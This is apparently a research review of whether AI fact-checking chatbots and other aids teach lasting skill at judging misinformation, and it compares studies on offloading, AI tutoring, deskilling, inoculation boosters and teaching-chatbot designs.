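*Offloading* means letting a tool do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves. If the chatbot finds the source, compares the dates and draws the conclusion, the user practises none of those steps. She should then do no better on new items than before, and worse than someone who spent the same time checking claims without help.

Offloading, or letting the assistant do the checking, shouldn't by itself quickly push someone below their starting level. Participants in the month-long study spent only about two hours in its sessions, and presumably went on judging news as usual in between. Losing an established skill through lack of practice would probably take much heavier use of the assistant. To isolate the effect of offloading, researchers could give everyone the same facts and advice, but randomly assign half to do the checking themselves.

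A simpler possibility is that the chatbot supplies facts about one claim, and those facts don't apply to the next. People should then get better at judging the claims they discussed, for as long as they remember the answers, and stay the same on everything else. Churina and colleagues found roughly this with written claims, as did Corbett and Tangen with misconceptions about psychology. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a general lesson, such as how to trace an old photograph, to a random subset of conversations. If the lesson helped people judge new photographs even though the chatbot still did all the checking in those conversations, lack of practice couldn't have been the only obstacle.

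### Why scores might fall

People who come to trust a reliable chatbot may become less vigilant and look less hard for signs of a fake, even when the chatbot is absent, as Rani and colleagues suggest in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Jaidka and colleagues propose a related mechanism, in which a responsive, confident chatbot leads people to trust its verdict without practising its method. Lower vigilance should mainly make people mistake fakes for real items, because real items have no signs of fakery to miss. Researchers could test whether trust lowers vigilance by randomly varying whether people see the chatbot make a mistake, then measuring how long they spend on new items.

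People could also become more willing to answer "real" even if they look just as carefully as before. A chatbot that repeatedly explains why odd-looking photographs are genuine might teach them that odd things are often true. They would then miss more fakes but correctly accept more real items. Researchers can check for this by reporting sensitivity and response bias separately.

Fatigue, boredom or lost motivation would make people answer more carelessly, so their accuracy should fall towards chance on both real and fake items. Fatigue should pass by the next session, though boredom with the study might grow. To test this, a control group could have an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic before judging the same items.

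Finally, the later items may just have been harder. Scores would then fall whether or not people had used a chatbot. Rotating the items between sessions would test for this.

The table compares these predictions with the results of the month-long study.

| Explanation | Accuracy on new fakes | Accuracy on new real items | Do scores recover between sessions? | Would a no-AI group show the same pattern? |
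|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading | No gain | No gain | No loss to recover from | Not if it learned from practice |
| Facts about one claim | No gain | No gain | No loss to recover from | Yes |
| Lower vigilance | Falls | Stays level or rises a little | Probably | No |
| Leaning towards "real" | Falls | Rises | Only if the leaning fades | No |
| Fatigue or boredom | Falls | Falls | Yes for fatigue, not for boredom | Yes, if its sessions were as long and dull |
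| Harder items | Falls if the fakes are harder | Falls if the real items are harder | Depends on the next set | Yes |
| **Month-long study** | **Fell about 26 points** | **Fell about 3 points, possibly by chance** | **Unclear** | **No such group** |

### Which explanations fit the two main studies?

The month-long results suggest that people became worse at telling fake items from real ones, as well as more inclined to answer "real". Suppose they began by judging 73% of both fake and real items correctly, and accuracy on fakes then fell by 26 points. If their ability to tell the two apart hadn't changed, accuracy on real items would have risen by 17 points, to about 90%, under a signal detection model. The reported standard error allows a rise of at most 9 points.

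Careless answering alone doesn't explain the results well either, since the data are consistent with a fall of at most 15 points on real items, compared with 26 on fakes. Fatigue could still have contributed if tired people stopped looking for faults and answered "real" by default.

Lower vigilance and harder fakes fit the results better because both can reduce accuracy on fakes while barely affecting accuracy on real items. Recovery between sessions would help distinguish these explanations. Rani and colleagues think they see some recovery, but the scores are too imprecise to show it. Harder fakes are the simpler explanation because they require no change in the participants. In the three-country experiment, Singapore's control group improved between sessions without using a chatbot, probably because the items differed.

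The three-country experiment offers little support for complacency as an explanation. Averaged across countries, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's confidence in their judgements. In India, the only country with a hint of harm on new claims, confidence fell by 0.14 standard deviations (p = .037). That drop would be surprising if misplaced trust had made Indian participants careless. However, this is one significant result among several tests, and people gave the ratings on the day, so they may have felt differently a week later.

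Jaidka and colleagues also examined what people typed after the chatbot's final summary. Only 76 of 6,280 logged conversations contained a substantive reply, and most of these replies accepted the verdict (for example, "I will accept this as fact"). The replies are consistent with people learning the verdict but not how to reach it themselves, though so few replies may not be typical. They can't show that people became less careful elsewhere, because accepting a correct verdict is sensible.

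People may have failed to learn because they left the checking to the chatbot, or because the facts it gave them applied only to the claim being checked. Neither study can separate these two explanations. In the published conversations, the chatbot did most of the checking and also said little that would apply to another photograph. Experiments on other tasks can help, because in some of them researchers varied how much work the AI did.

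### School mathematics, with answers or with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) reports the best-known of these experiments, which studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute sessions. Teachers reviewed a topic, then students practised problems on it and sat a closed-book exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

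The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. One group used only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
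| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base, compared with textbooks | +14 points | −5.4 points |
| GPT Tutor, compared with textbooks | +36 points | −0.4 points |

The widely quoted 17% drop is the 5.4-point shortfall as a percentage of the control group's score. The 95% interval for the shortfall runs from about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but didn't raise exam scores, even though practice scores more than doubled.

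GPT Base could have done harm by giving wrong answers or by sparing students the effort. When the researchers asked it for the answer, it was right only 51% of the time. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, compared problems it often got wrong with those it rarely did. Errors in its reasoning sharply reduced practice scores, which suggests that students were copying. The same errors made little difference to exam scores, so the researchers conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch.

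That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. On problems where GPT Base made no errors, the estimated harm to exam scores was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Arithmetic errors may also have lowered exam scores. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions not to reveal them, so comparing the two chatbots can't show which feature protected students.

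The 3.5-point estimate is more relevant to the month-long news study, whose chatbot was right about every item. The mathematics experiment also measured missed learning, since it compared students who had used AI with students who had practised with textbooks. It doesn't show that anyone became worse at mathematics than before. The students' overconfidence may carry over more directly to news. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

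### Programming and fractions

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers learning Trio, a code library that none of them had used. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that hosted the research. The gap in the paper itself is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

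The largest gap between developers with and without AI was on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. Finding errors in code is closer to judging news than solving equations is, because it also involves noticing that something plausible is wrong.

How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who had it write all their code scored 39% on the quiz, and those who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code scored 24%. Those who asked only conceptual questions scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. But only two to seven people used the assistant in each of these ways. They also chose how to use it, so developers who understood more may have asked better questions.

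Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group. In their second fractions experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. These groups' pre-test scores didn't differ significantly, which makes prior ability a less likely explanation. But the pre-test had only three easy problems, so it can't rule out prior ability, and people who ask for answers may also care less about the task.

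People who lose an assistant may also give up sooner. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. If people would have solved the skipped problems as often as the ones they attempted, the extra skipping would account for roughly two-fifths of the gap in correct answers in each experiment. The rest would have to come from the AI group doing worse on the problems they attempted.

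In a news test, someone who has stopped trying still has to choose "real" or "fake", so lost motivation would look like lost skill. The fraction experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so a lasting loss of ability is unlikely, but a temporary drop in effort is fairly plausible.

It can also be hard to stop study participants from using AI when they are supposed to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% did so in another pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

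### Advice with and without a verdict

The clearest evidence on why explanations may fail to teach comes from research on nutrition. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments in which people made decisions about food with simulated AI advice. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation before deciding chose better but learned nothing measurable. The result was the same when people chose first and saw the advice afterwards.

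In the remaining experiment, people saw an explanation but no recommendation, so they had to work out the answer from it. They made better decisions and also learned. This supports the offloading account, because useful information was available in all three experiments, but people learned from it only when they needed it to reach a decision.

This matters for fact-checking chatbots, which mainly give verdicts. Readers may learn little from an explanation beneath "this is false" because they already have the answer. But unless the explanation also included a method that people could reuse, withholding the verdict might teach them less about news than it did about food. A fact about nutrition can apply to many later meals, while the date of a flood helps them check only one photograph.

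### Do doctors lose a skill they already have?

The experiments so far involved people who were learning something. Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, test whether experts lose an existing skill. An AI system marks possible growths on the video.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

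This was the only direct evidence of deskilling found in the review's search. The study was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could have caused the fall. The month-long news study has much the same weakness, since a change in the headlines could have affected its results.

A Norwegian trial then tested for the same effect and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

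| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI, but showed no clear improvement afterwards. They appeared to keep part of the gain, but the doctors with low detection rates carried out few of the final procedures. After adjusting for who performed each procedure, the odds of finding a growth were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). This resembles the news results, where AI helped at the time but had no clear effect on skill afterwards, good or bad.

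The trial doesn't refute the Polish study. For experienced doctors, its interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, and chance could explain the difference between the two estimates. The AI gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it. Among inexperienced doctors, gains from two years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill, and the trial had no parallel control group to measure the effect of practice alone.

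Colonoscopy and judging news both involve looking for something uncommon and easy to miss. But the detection system runs constantly and flags findings unprompted, while a chatbot responds only when asked, so a doctor has more opportunity to stop looking than a chatbot user does. If months of such use have an uncertain effect on experts, three chatbot sessions seem unlikely to erode a lifelong habit of judging news.

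### When help does teach

Several experiments contradict the idea that AI help generally weakens skill. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people learning mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of people who received help written by human tutors.

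The experiment by Contractor and Reyes is more informative because students used ordinary chatbots however they liked. By the researchers' adjusted estimates, students with access to AI kept about three-quarters of their lead on the knowledge test a week later. They had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. The AI did some of the drafting, which left students more time to learn the facts the test covered.

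This may help explain why results differ so much between tasks. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the AI could do what the test later required, whether solving an equation or fixing an error. In the essay experiment, it mostly replaced work that the knowledge test didn't measure. When students had the chatbot draft their essays, the improvement in essay quality disappeared a week later, once they had to write alone.

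Fact-checking chatbots seem closer to the unfavourable case, because they find the evidence and reach the verdict for users, who must do both themselves in an unaided news test. But this is only a reason to expect that users will miss a chance to learn, and adults who already judge news fairly well have less to learn than students meeting a new topic.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the wider evidence, with unaided ability often unchanged or lower after AI help, depending on how people interact with the system. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Records of chatbot use cover millions of people but don't show what any of them can do alone.

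## Has any training, with or without a chatbot, produced a skill that lasts?

Some training without a chatbot has left people better at judging new items two to four weeks later, though the gains are usually small and some disappear when researchers test again. Chatbots built for teaching may eventually do as well or better, but so far their designers mostly haven't tested whether they produce a lasting skill.

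*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations for media-literacy training, which is a useful benchmark. With an effect of that size, the average trained person does better than about 64% of untrained people.

### How quickly inoculation fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, by Maertens and colleagues, reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how the effects of inoculation fade. Trained participants read a text, played the Bad News game or watched a short video, and some received a booster eight or nine days later. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, compared with an untrained control group.

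| Training | What people judged | Straight after | 8–9 days later | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate misinformation | How far scientists agree on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | Misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (possibly chance) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | Manipulative and neutral posts | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

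The text's effect lasted, but that doesn't show that people learned a skill. The text prepared them for misinformation about the scientific consensus on climate change, and the test used a misleading petition on the same subject, so they only had to remember the rebuttal, not apply a skill to a new subject. The game did teach general techniques, but its score covers only misleading posts, so even the large immediate effect could partly come from players growing more suspicious of all posts.

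The video comes closest to producing a lasting skill. It explained how people use emotional language to mislead, and a month later viewers were still better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones on a range of topics. The effect size was 0.23, which means the average viewer did better than about 59% of people who saw no training video. The skill is also narrower than spotting misinformation, because true stories can use manipulative language and false ones can be neutral, like the headline about the flooded airport, which contains no emotional language.

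The video may not explain the whole effect, since everyone in that experiment also rated posts right after watching it. Capewell and colleagues found that an inoculation video had almost no effect after 48 hours unless people took an immediate test. Maertens and colleagues themselves count such a test as a kind of booster, and report that without any booster the effects of the game and the video were no longer statistically significant within two weeks.

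The effect of a booster video depended on its content. One video explained again how to spot emotional language, another only reminded people that misinformation is a threat, and a third repeated the original video. A month after the training, the effect was 0.44 with the explanation, 0.26 with the reminder and 0.25 with the repeat, compared with 0.23 without any booster. The difference between the explanation and no booster is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. For the text training, rereading the same text as a booster was not significantly more effective than reading it once (p = .085).

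The researchers conclude that the effects last as long as people remember the training, and that motivation plays a minor part. Their data mostly support this. The boosters improved memory of the lesson but not motivation, and people lost most of the effect early, as they do with other memories. But watching the original video twice improved memory at least as much as the explanation did, but had a much smaller effect on judgement. Remembering a lesson may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

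### Tips, an hour of teaching and lateral reading

Much shorter lessons can also work for a while. In 2020, Guess and colleagues showed people in the United States and India a list of tips for spotting false news, modelled on a Facebook campaign. The tips improved discernment between mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians. They also made people slightly more doubtful of mainstream news, but reduced belief in false news by more. Several weeks later, some of the gain in discernment remained in the United States but not in India. In a largely rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect.

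Longer teaching doesn't necessarily work better. In an experiment with 1,224 people during India's 2019 election, Badrinathan gave some of them an hour of in-person media-literacy training. On average, the training did not make them significantly better at identifying misinformation. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side, which suggests that political loyalty can stop people from applying a lesson they understood.

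*Lateral reading* means checking a source by consulting other sources about it, instead of studying the page. For the airport photograph, that could mean opening the airport's website or searching for earlier copies of the picture. Geissler and colleagues note that other researchers have taught lateral reading to improve judgements of text, but consider it too slow and demanding for everyday use. The time and effort are a good reason not to check everything, but they matter less when someone is checking a single post before forwarding it to her family.

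Experiments can also miss the benefit of lateral reading, because it can't help on a test that rules out searching, like the one in the month-long study. A test that allows searching measures people's search habits as well as their ability to recognize a fake, and the habits may matter more in everyday life. Such habits may partly explain why the people who checked claims for themselves scored high in Churina and colleagues' experiment, although the researchers recruited that group separately.

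### Lessons on AI-generated images

Geissler and colleagues ran one of the better tests of a lasting skill. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons on AI-generated images or to no lesson, then asked them to judge 15 images, ten of them fake. Two weeks later, participants judged another 15. The researchers varied which set participants saw first.

The lessons took different approaches:

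- *Written tips* described five kinds of error, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and skin that looks too perfect.
- *Illustrated tips* added an example image for each error.
- *A game* gave people 30 seconds to click on the error in each example.
- *Feedback* had people judge ten images and told them after each one whether they were right.
- *An explanation* described how image generators work.

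The illustrated tips worked best, raising accuracy on fakes by 13 percentage points. Written tips raised it by 7.5 points, and the other three lessons had no significant effect. After two weeks, none of the five groups was significantly ahead of the control group. The researchers then registered their analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with 600 people. This time, the benefit of the illustrated tips lasted.

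| Share judged correctly | Fakes, same day | Real images, same day | Fakes, two weeks later | Real images, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no lesson | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% | 81.7% |
| First experiment, illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 80.2% |
| Repeat, no lesson | 68.5% | 83.3% | 68.9% | 78.7% |
| Repeat, illustrated tips | 81.1% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 75.7% |

The two follow-ups conflict less than their significance tests suggest. Accuracy on fakes was 5 points higher with the tips in the first experiment and 9 points higher in the repeat. The average, weighted by sample size, is about 6 points, which chance would not easily explain.

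Some of that gain probably came from extra suspicion, because people who had seen the tips were also slightly less accurate on real images two weeks later. In the first experiment, the gain on a discernment score combining both kinds of image was 9 points on the day and 3 points later. In the repeat, it was 12 points on the day and nearly 6 later, so roughly two-fifths of the benefit lasted across the two experiments.

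Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their tests for "no meaningful difference" were inconclusive. In the first experiment, the interval for the illustrated tips included a fall of up to 9 points in accuracy on real images.

The month-long chatbot study is still a useful comparison because its fakes were also AI-generated images. A few screens of general advice helped people detect new fakes on the same day, whereas a whole session of conversation with the chatbot did not in its pilot study. The chatbot in the month-long study seldom pointed out visual faults, so it may have taught little because little of what it said would apply to the next image. However, the images in that study had captions, which made the task somewhat different.

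Even a skill that people retain can go out of date. The illustrated tips pointed out mistakes such as merged hands and a saucer floating in the air, which a newer image generator may not make. The tips also wouldn't help with the airport photograph, which is real. Knowing how to trace a picture to its source should stay useful for longer than knowing which faults to look for.

### Six months of fact-checks by WhatsApp

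Someone who often asks a chatbot about doubtful claims regularly receives short fact-checks. The closest precedent for this is probably a six-month experiment in South Africa by Bowles, Croke and colleagues. The organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks every two weeks, either as one-sentence texts with links or as a podcast, while a control group received none. Most earlier research had tested one-off efforts in high-income countries, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*.

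According to the Duke Center for International Development, the fact-checks improved people's ability to identify new political and health misinformation, especially when the researchers paid them to take in the content. The researchers made these payments through monthly quizzes, giving more money to people who answered most of the questions correctly. Belief in true stories did not change systematically, so people had become better at telling true stories from false ones, not just more suspicious of everything. They did not report verifying stories more often, though, so they seem to have become better at judging stories without becoming keener to check them.

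These results suggest that facts about one claim may help people judge the next. The text messages gave only a verdict and a link, but they improved discernment at least as much as any version of the podcast, which explained how the fact-checkers had reached their verdicts. This may be because more people read a one-sentence text than listened to a podcast for six to eight minutes. People may also have learned what tends to be false from nearly 40 verdicts over six months, which they could not have done from four items in a single session. If so, months of ordinary chatbot use might teach people something that the existing experiments were too short to detect.

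But the final survey came at the end of the six months, when the messages were still arriving or had only just stopped, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted afterwards. Of the 7,331 people who learned which group they were in, 4,543 completed that survey, and those who stayed were unusually engaged. Participants were also paid to remember the answers, unlike most chatbot users.

### A chatbot that argues the wrong side

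MindFort is a web-based system meant to inoculate people against misinformation through conversation. Its chatbot, Forty, runs on GPT-4o and plays devil's advocate. It presents a misconception, such as the idea that daily brushing damages the teeth, and challenges the user to disprove it. If the user disagrees, Forty asks for reasons and suggests looking for evidence. When one participant asked for sources, Forty declined, explaining that finding them independently would make the participant better at countering misinformation, but it referred another participant to a scientific database and suggested search terms.

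Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, tested MindFort on 65 people and analysed the results of 61. Each person took four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. A lesson went as follows:

1. The participant rated how certain she was of a true claim, on a 15-point scale.
2. She talked to Forty, read an essay supporting the claim, wrote short rebuttals of four misconceptions, or skipped this step. Everyone did each of these once, in varying order.
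3. She rated her certainty again.
4. She read a persuasive essay against the claim, with misused citations.
5. She rated her certainty a third time.

After the misleading essay, certainty fell by an average of 0.5 points among people who had talked to Forty and 2.18 points among those who had received no training. A direct comparison of these two groups was significant (p = .001), but the overall test for any difference among the four conditions was not (p = .09), and Forty was not significantly better than either reading or writing.

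The benefit looks much smaller in a second analysis, which used a mixed model to account for differences between people and between topics. Certainty fell by 1.72 points without training, and the fall was only 0.32 points smaller with Forty (p = .393). The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 points worse than no training to 1.1 points better.

The averages for the different stages of the lesson also don't add up:

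| Average change in certainty | From before the training to after it | From after the training to after the essay | Over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Forty | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

A rise of 0.24 followed by a fall of 0.50 should leave people 0.26 points less certain than they began, not 1.35. This is probably because Szabó and colleagues removed outliers, and different people counted as outliers at different stages. If so, the small fall of 0.50 depends partly on whose answers they left out. Over the whole lesson, people lost less certainty after reading an essay than after talking to Forty, but none of these pairwise differences was significant.

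The researchers also report that Forty outperformed reading and writing after they adjusted for each person's susceptibility. To adjust, they subtracted each person's change under a training condition from that person's change without training. Each person's change without training is the same number whichever training it is compared with, so the adjustment doesn't alter the size of the gap between two kinds of training. It can't by itself explain why the p-value for the comparison with reading fell from .07 to .004. The removal of outliers may again be responsible.

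Even a clear advantage would not have shown that people had learned to detect misinformation. The study did not test people on new claims. The essay repeated the misconceptions that Forty had discussed, and people read it straight afterwards. Szabó and colleagues say they did not include a delay because the participants were crowdworkers, and note that the effects of inoculation usually show more clearly after one. Every claim that people defended was true, so someone who had only become more stubborn would have scored as well as someone who had become more discerning.

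### Tools that teach people to spot bad arguments

Other designers have focused on logical fallacies, which are arguments that persuade despite faulty reasoning. A reader who can recognise a fallacy could in principle do so on any subject.

LFTutor, described by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, debates with someone who accepts a faulty argument. Suppose he thinks that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of hers was involved in a scandal. LFTutor separates this into a claim (she is unfit), evidence (the friend's scandal) and an assumption linking them (a friend's conduct reflects on her). It then handles each of his replies in four steps:

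1. It checks whether he has raised a new objection or is repeating an old one.
2. It works out what his reply needs. He may have asked for an explanation, given no evidence, left an assumption unsupported, or made a complete argument with a flaw in it.
3. It chooses one response to match, which is to explain, ask for evidence, challenge the assumption or refute the argument.
4. A second language model checks that the reply does what LFTutor chose to do, and sends it back for rewriting if it doesn't.

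Twenty people debated two passages from American presidential debates with LFTutor and with an ordinary GPT-4o tutor. They rated LFTutor as more helpful (4.15 out of 5, against 3.35) and better on most measures of tutoring, such as asking for evidence and holding its position. The study didn't test what they had learned, either on unseen news or after a delay, so it shows that people liked the tutor's methods but not whether those methods work.

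*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension of the same name that highlights five kinds of fallacy on a web page, suggests searches about each highlighted passage and offers questions to think about. By design, it gives no verdict. Eighteen people used it in a single two-hour session. Each read two Reddit threads, one with the extension and one without, and wrote comments on the most dubious passages to help future readers.

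People started an average of 4.1 searches with the extension, compared with 2.9 without it, but much of the increase came from clicking on searches inside the extension. Their direct Google searches fell from 2.9 to 1.5, and the number of links they opened from search results fell from 2.6 to 1.1. People were relying on the software for some of the decisions about what to look up. The study didn't test what they would do once it was gone, or score the accuracy of their judgements.

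One participant reported needing the extension less over time because the same fallacies kept coming up. That would be the right kind of learning, but it's one person's impression of a short session. Three of the 18 participants admitted dismissing something as false because it contained a fallacy, which is a mistake, since people often make bad arguments for true conclusions. Someone trained only on fallacies could also miss a fake that contains no argument, like the airport headline.

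*Skeptik* (2025) describes another tool that uses a language model to flag fallacies in news, and likewise concentrates on the interface and how people worked with it. These studies are early tests of whether people can use the tools. They reasonably didn't measure lasting skill, so they can't serve as evidence of it.

### How might a chatbot teach better?

Researchers have suggested several ways to make a chatbot teach. The table shows how each would work for the woman with the airport photograph and where researchers have tried it.

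| Proposal | What the chatbot would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the verdict | Let her reach a conclusion before revealing that the airport is open | Helped people learn about nutrition; prevented harm in mathematics without adding a gain |
| Make her do the check | Have her search for the original photograph herself | Promising but non-random comparison with written claims; unclear result from MindFort |
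| Remove support step by step | Guide her through one photograph, give a hint on the next and stay silent on the third | None from the chatbot studies on misinformation |
| Space the practice | Return to the method a week later with a new photograph | Boosters helped after an inoculation video; no test of different schedules with a chatbot |
| Give feedback | Let her judge new photographs alone, then explain what she missed | Helped in inoculation games; ten rounds without explanations did not help with AI-generated images |

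*Withholding the verdict* has the most direct support, because it was the only arrangement in which people learned anything in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments. But the hints in the Turkish mathematics experiment didn't raise exam scores, so withholding the answer may be a more reliable way to preserve the learning people would have done anyway than to add to it.

Asking people to guess before telling them the answer is unlikely to be enough to build their skill. Participants in the month-long study and in one of the nutrition experiments gave their own answer first, and neither group showed a measurable improvement.

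*Making the user do the check* takes more than writing "ask questions" in the chatbot's instructions. When Shi and colleagues only told GPT-4o to act as an educator, it gave up its position in about 91% of 1,000 debates with simulated students. LFTutor, which uses a second model to check its replies, did so in 12%. Without that second model, the share of simulated debates in which LFTutor asked properly for evidence fell from 96% to 55%. An ordinary chatbot with a Socratic prompt may therefore soon go back to doing the checking itself.

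*Removing support step by step* makes sense because performing well with help is different from learning. If the chatbot helps equally with every photograph, a user may never find out which parts of the check she can't do alone. Gradually taking the help away would expose those parts while she could still ask about them. But the chatbot experiments on misinformation have either kept the help constant or removed it all at once for the test.

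Spacing out sessions doesn't help if the lesson contains nothing worth practising, and the two-week gaps between sessions in the month-long study brought no clear gain. The booster experiments suggest that, about a week after the lesson, the chatbot could send a short reminder of how to do the check. In those experiments, such a reminder worked better than repeating the whole lesson or warning people again about misinformation.

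*Feedback* seems to need an explanation, or a lot of practice, to work. In Geissler and colleagues' feedback lesson, people learned whether each of ten images was fake but not what gave it away, and they did no better when tested that day. They cite earlier work in which feedback on 128 images improved judgements of artificial faces, though accuracy stayed around chance. The feedback exercise that Leder and colleagues added to inoculation games worked better, perhaps because players had just learned which techniques to look for. A chatbot could explain each mistake individually, which a game can't easily do, but whether this makes feedback more effective is unknown.

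In the three-country experiment, a Socratic chatbot had already failed to produce a lasting gain, which is a problem for all five proposals. The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy in the month-long study is much too weak to outweigh that result. Supporters can fairly reply that the session was short and the chatbot did most of the checking, so the experiment is better evidence against that script than against teaching by questions in general.

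But the same reply could excuse any future failure, because designers can always say that a chatbot wasn't Socratic enough. To avoid this, designers should decide beforehand which steps users must complete. For an out-of-context image, the user might have to find an earlier copy of the photograph, compare the dates and places, and state a conclusion before the chatbot gives its own. Researchers could then count how many people completed all the steps. If most people did, and still judged new photographs no better a month later, the method would have failed a fair test.

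Even a method that worked would have to overcome people's impatience. One participant who tried Iffy-or-Not complained that it kept asking him questions when he wanted a simple answer. The South African fact-checks had their strongest effects when people had a financial reason to absorb them. A chatbot would fail someone about to leave for the airport if it taught her to trace photographs instead of telling her whether the airport was open. A teaching mode probably makes more sense as an option that people choose or a teacher assigns, with a direct answer as the default.
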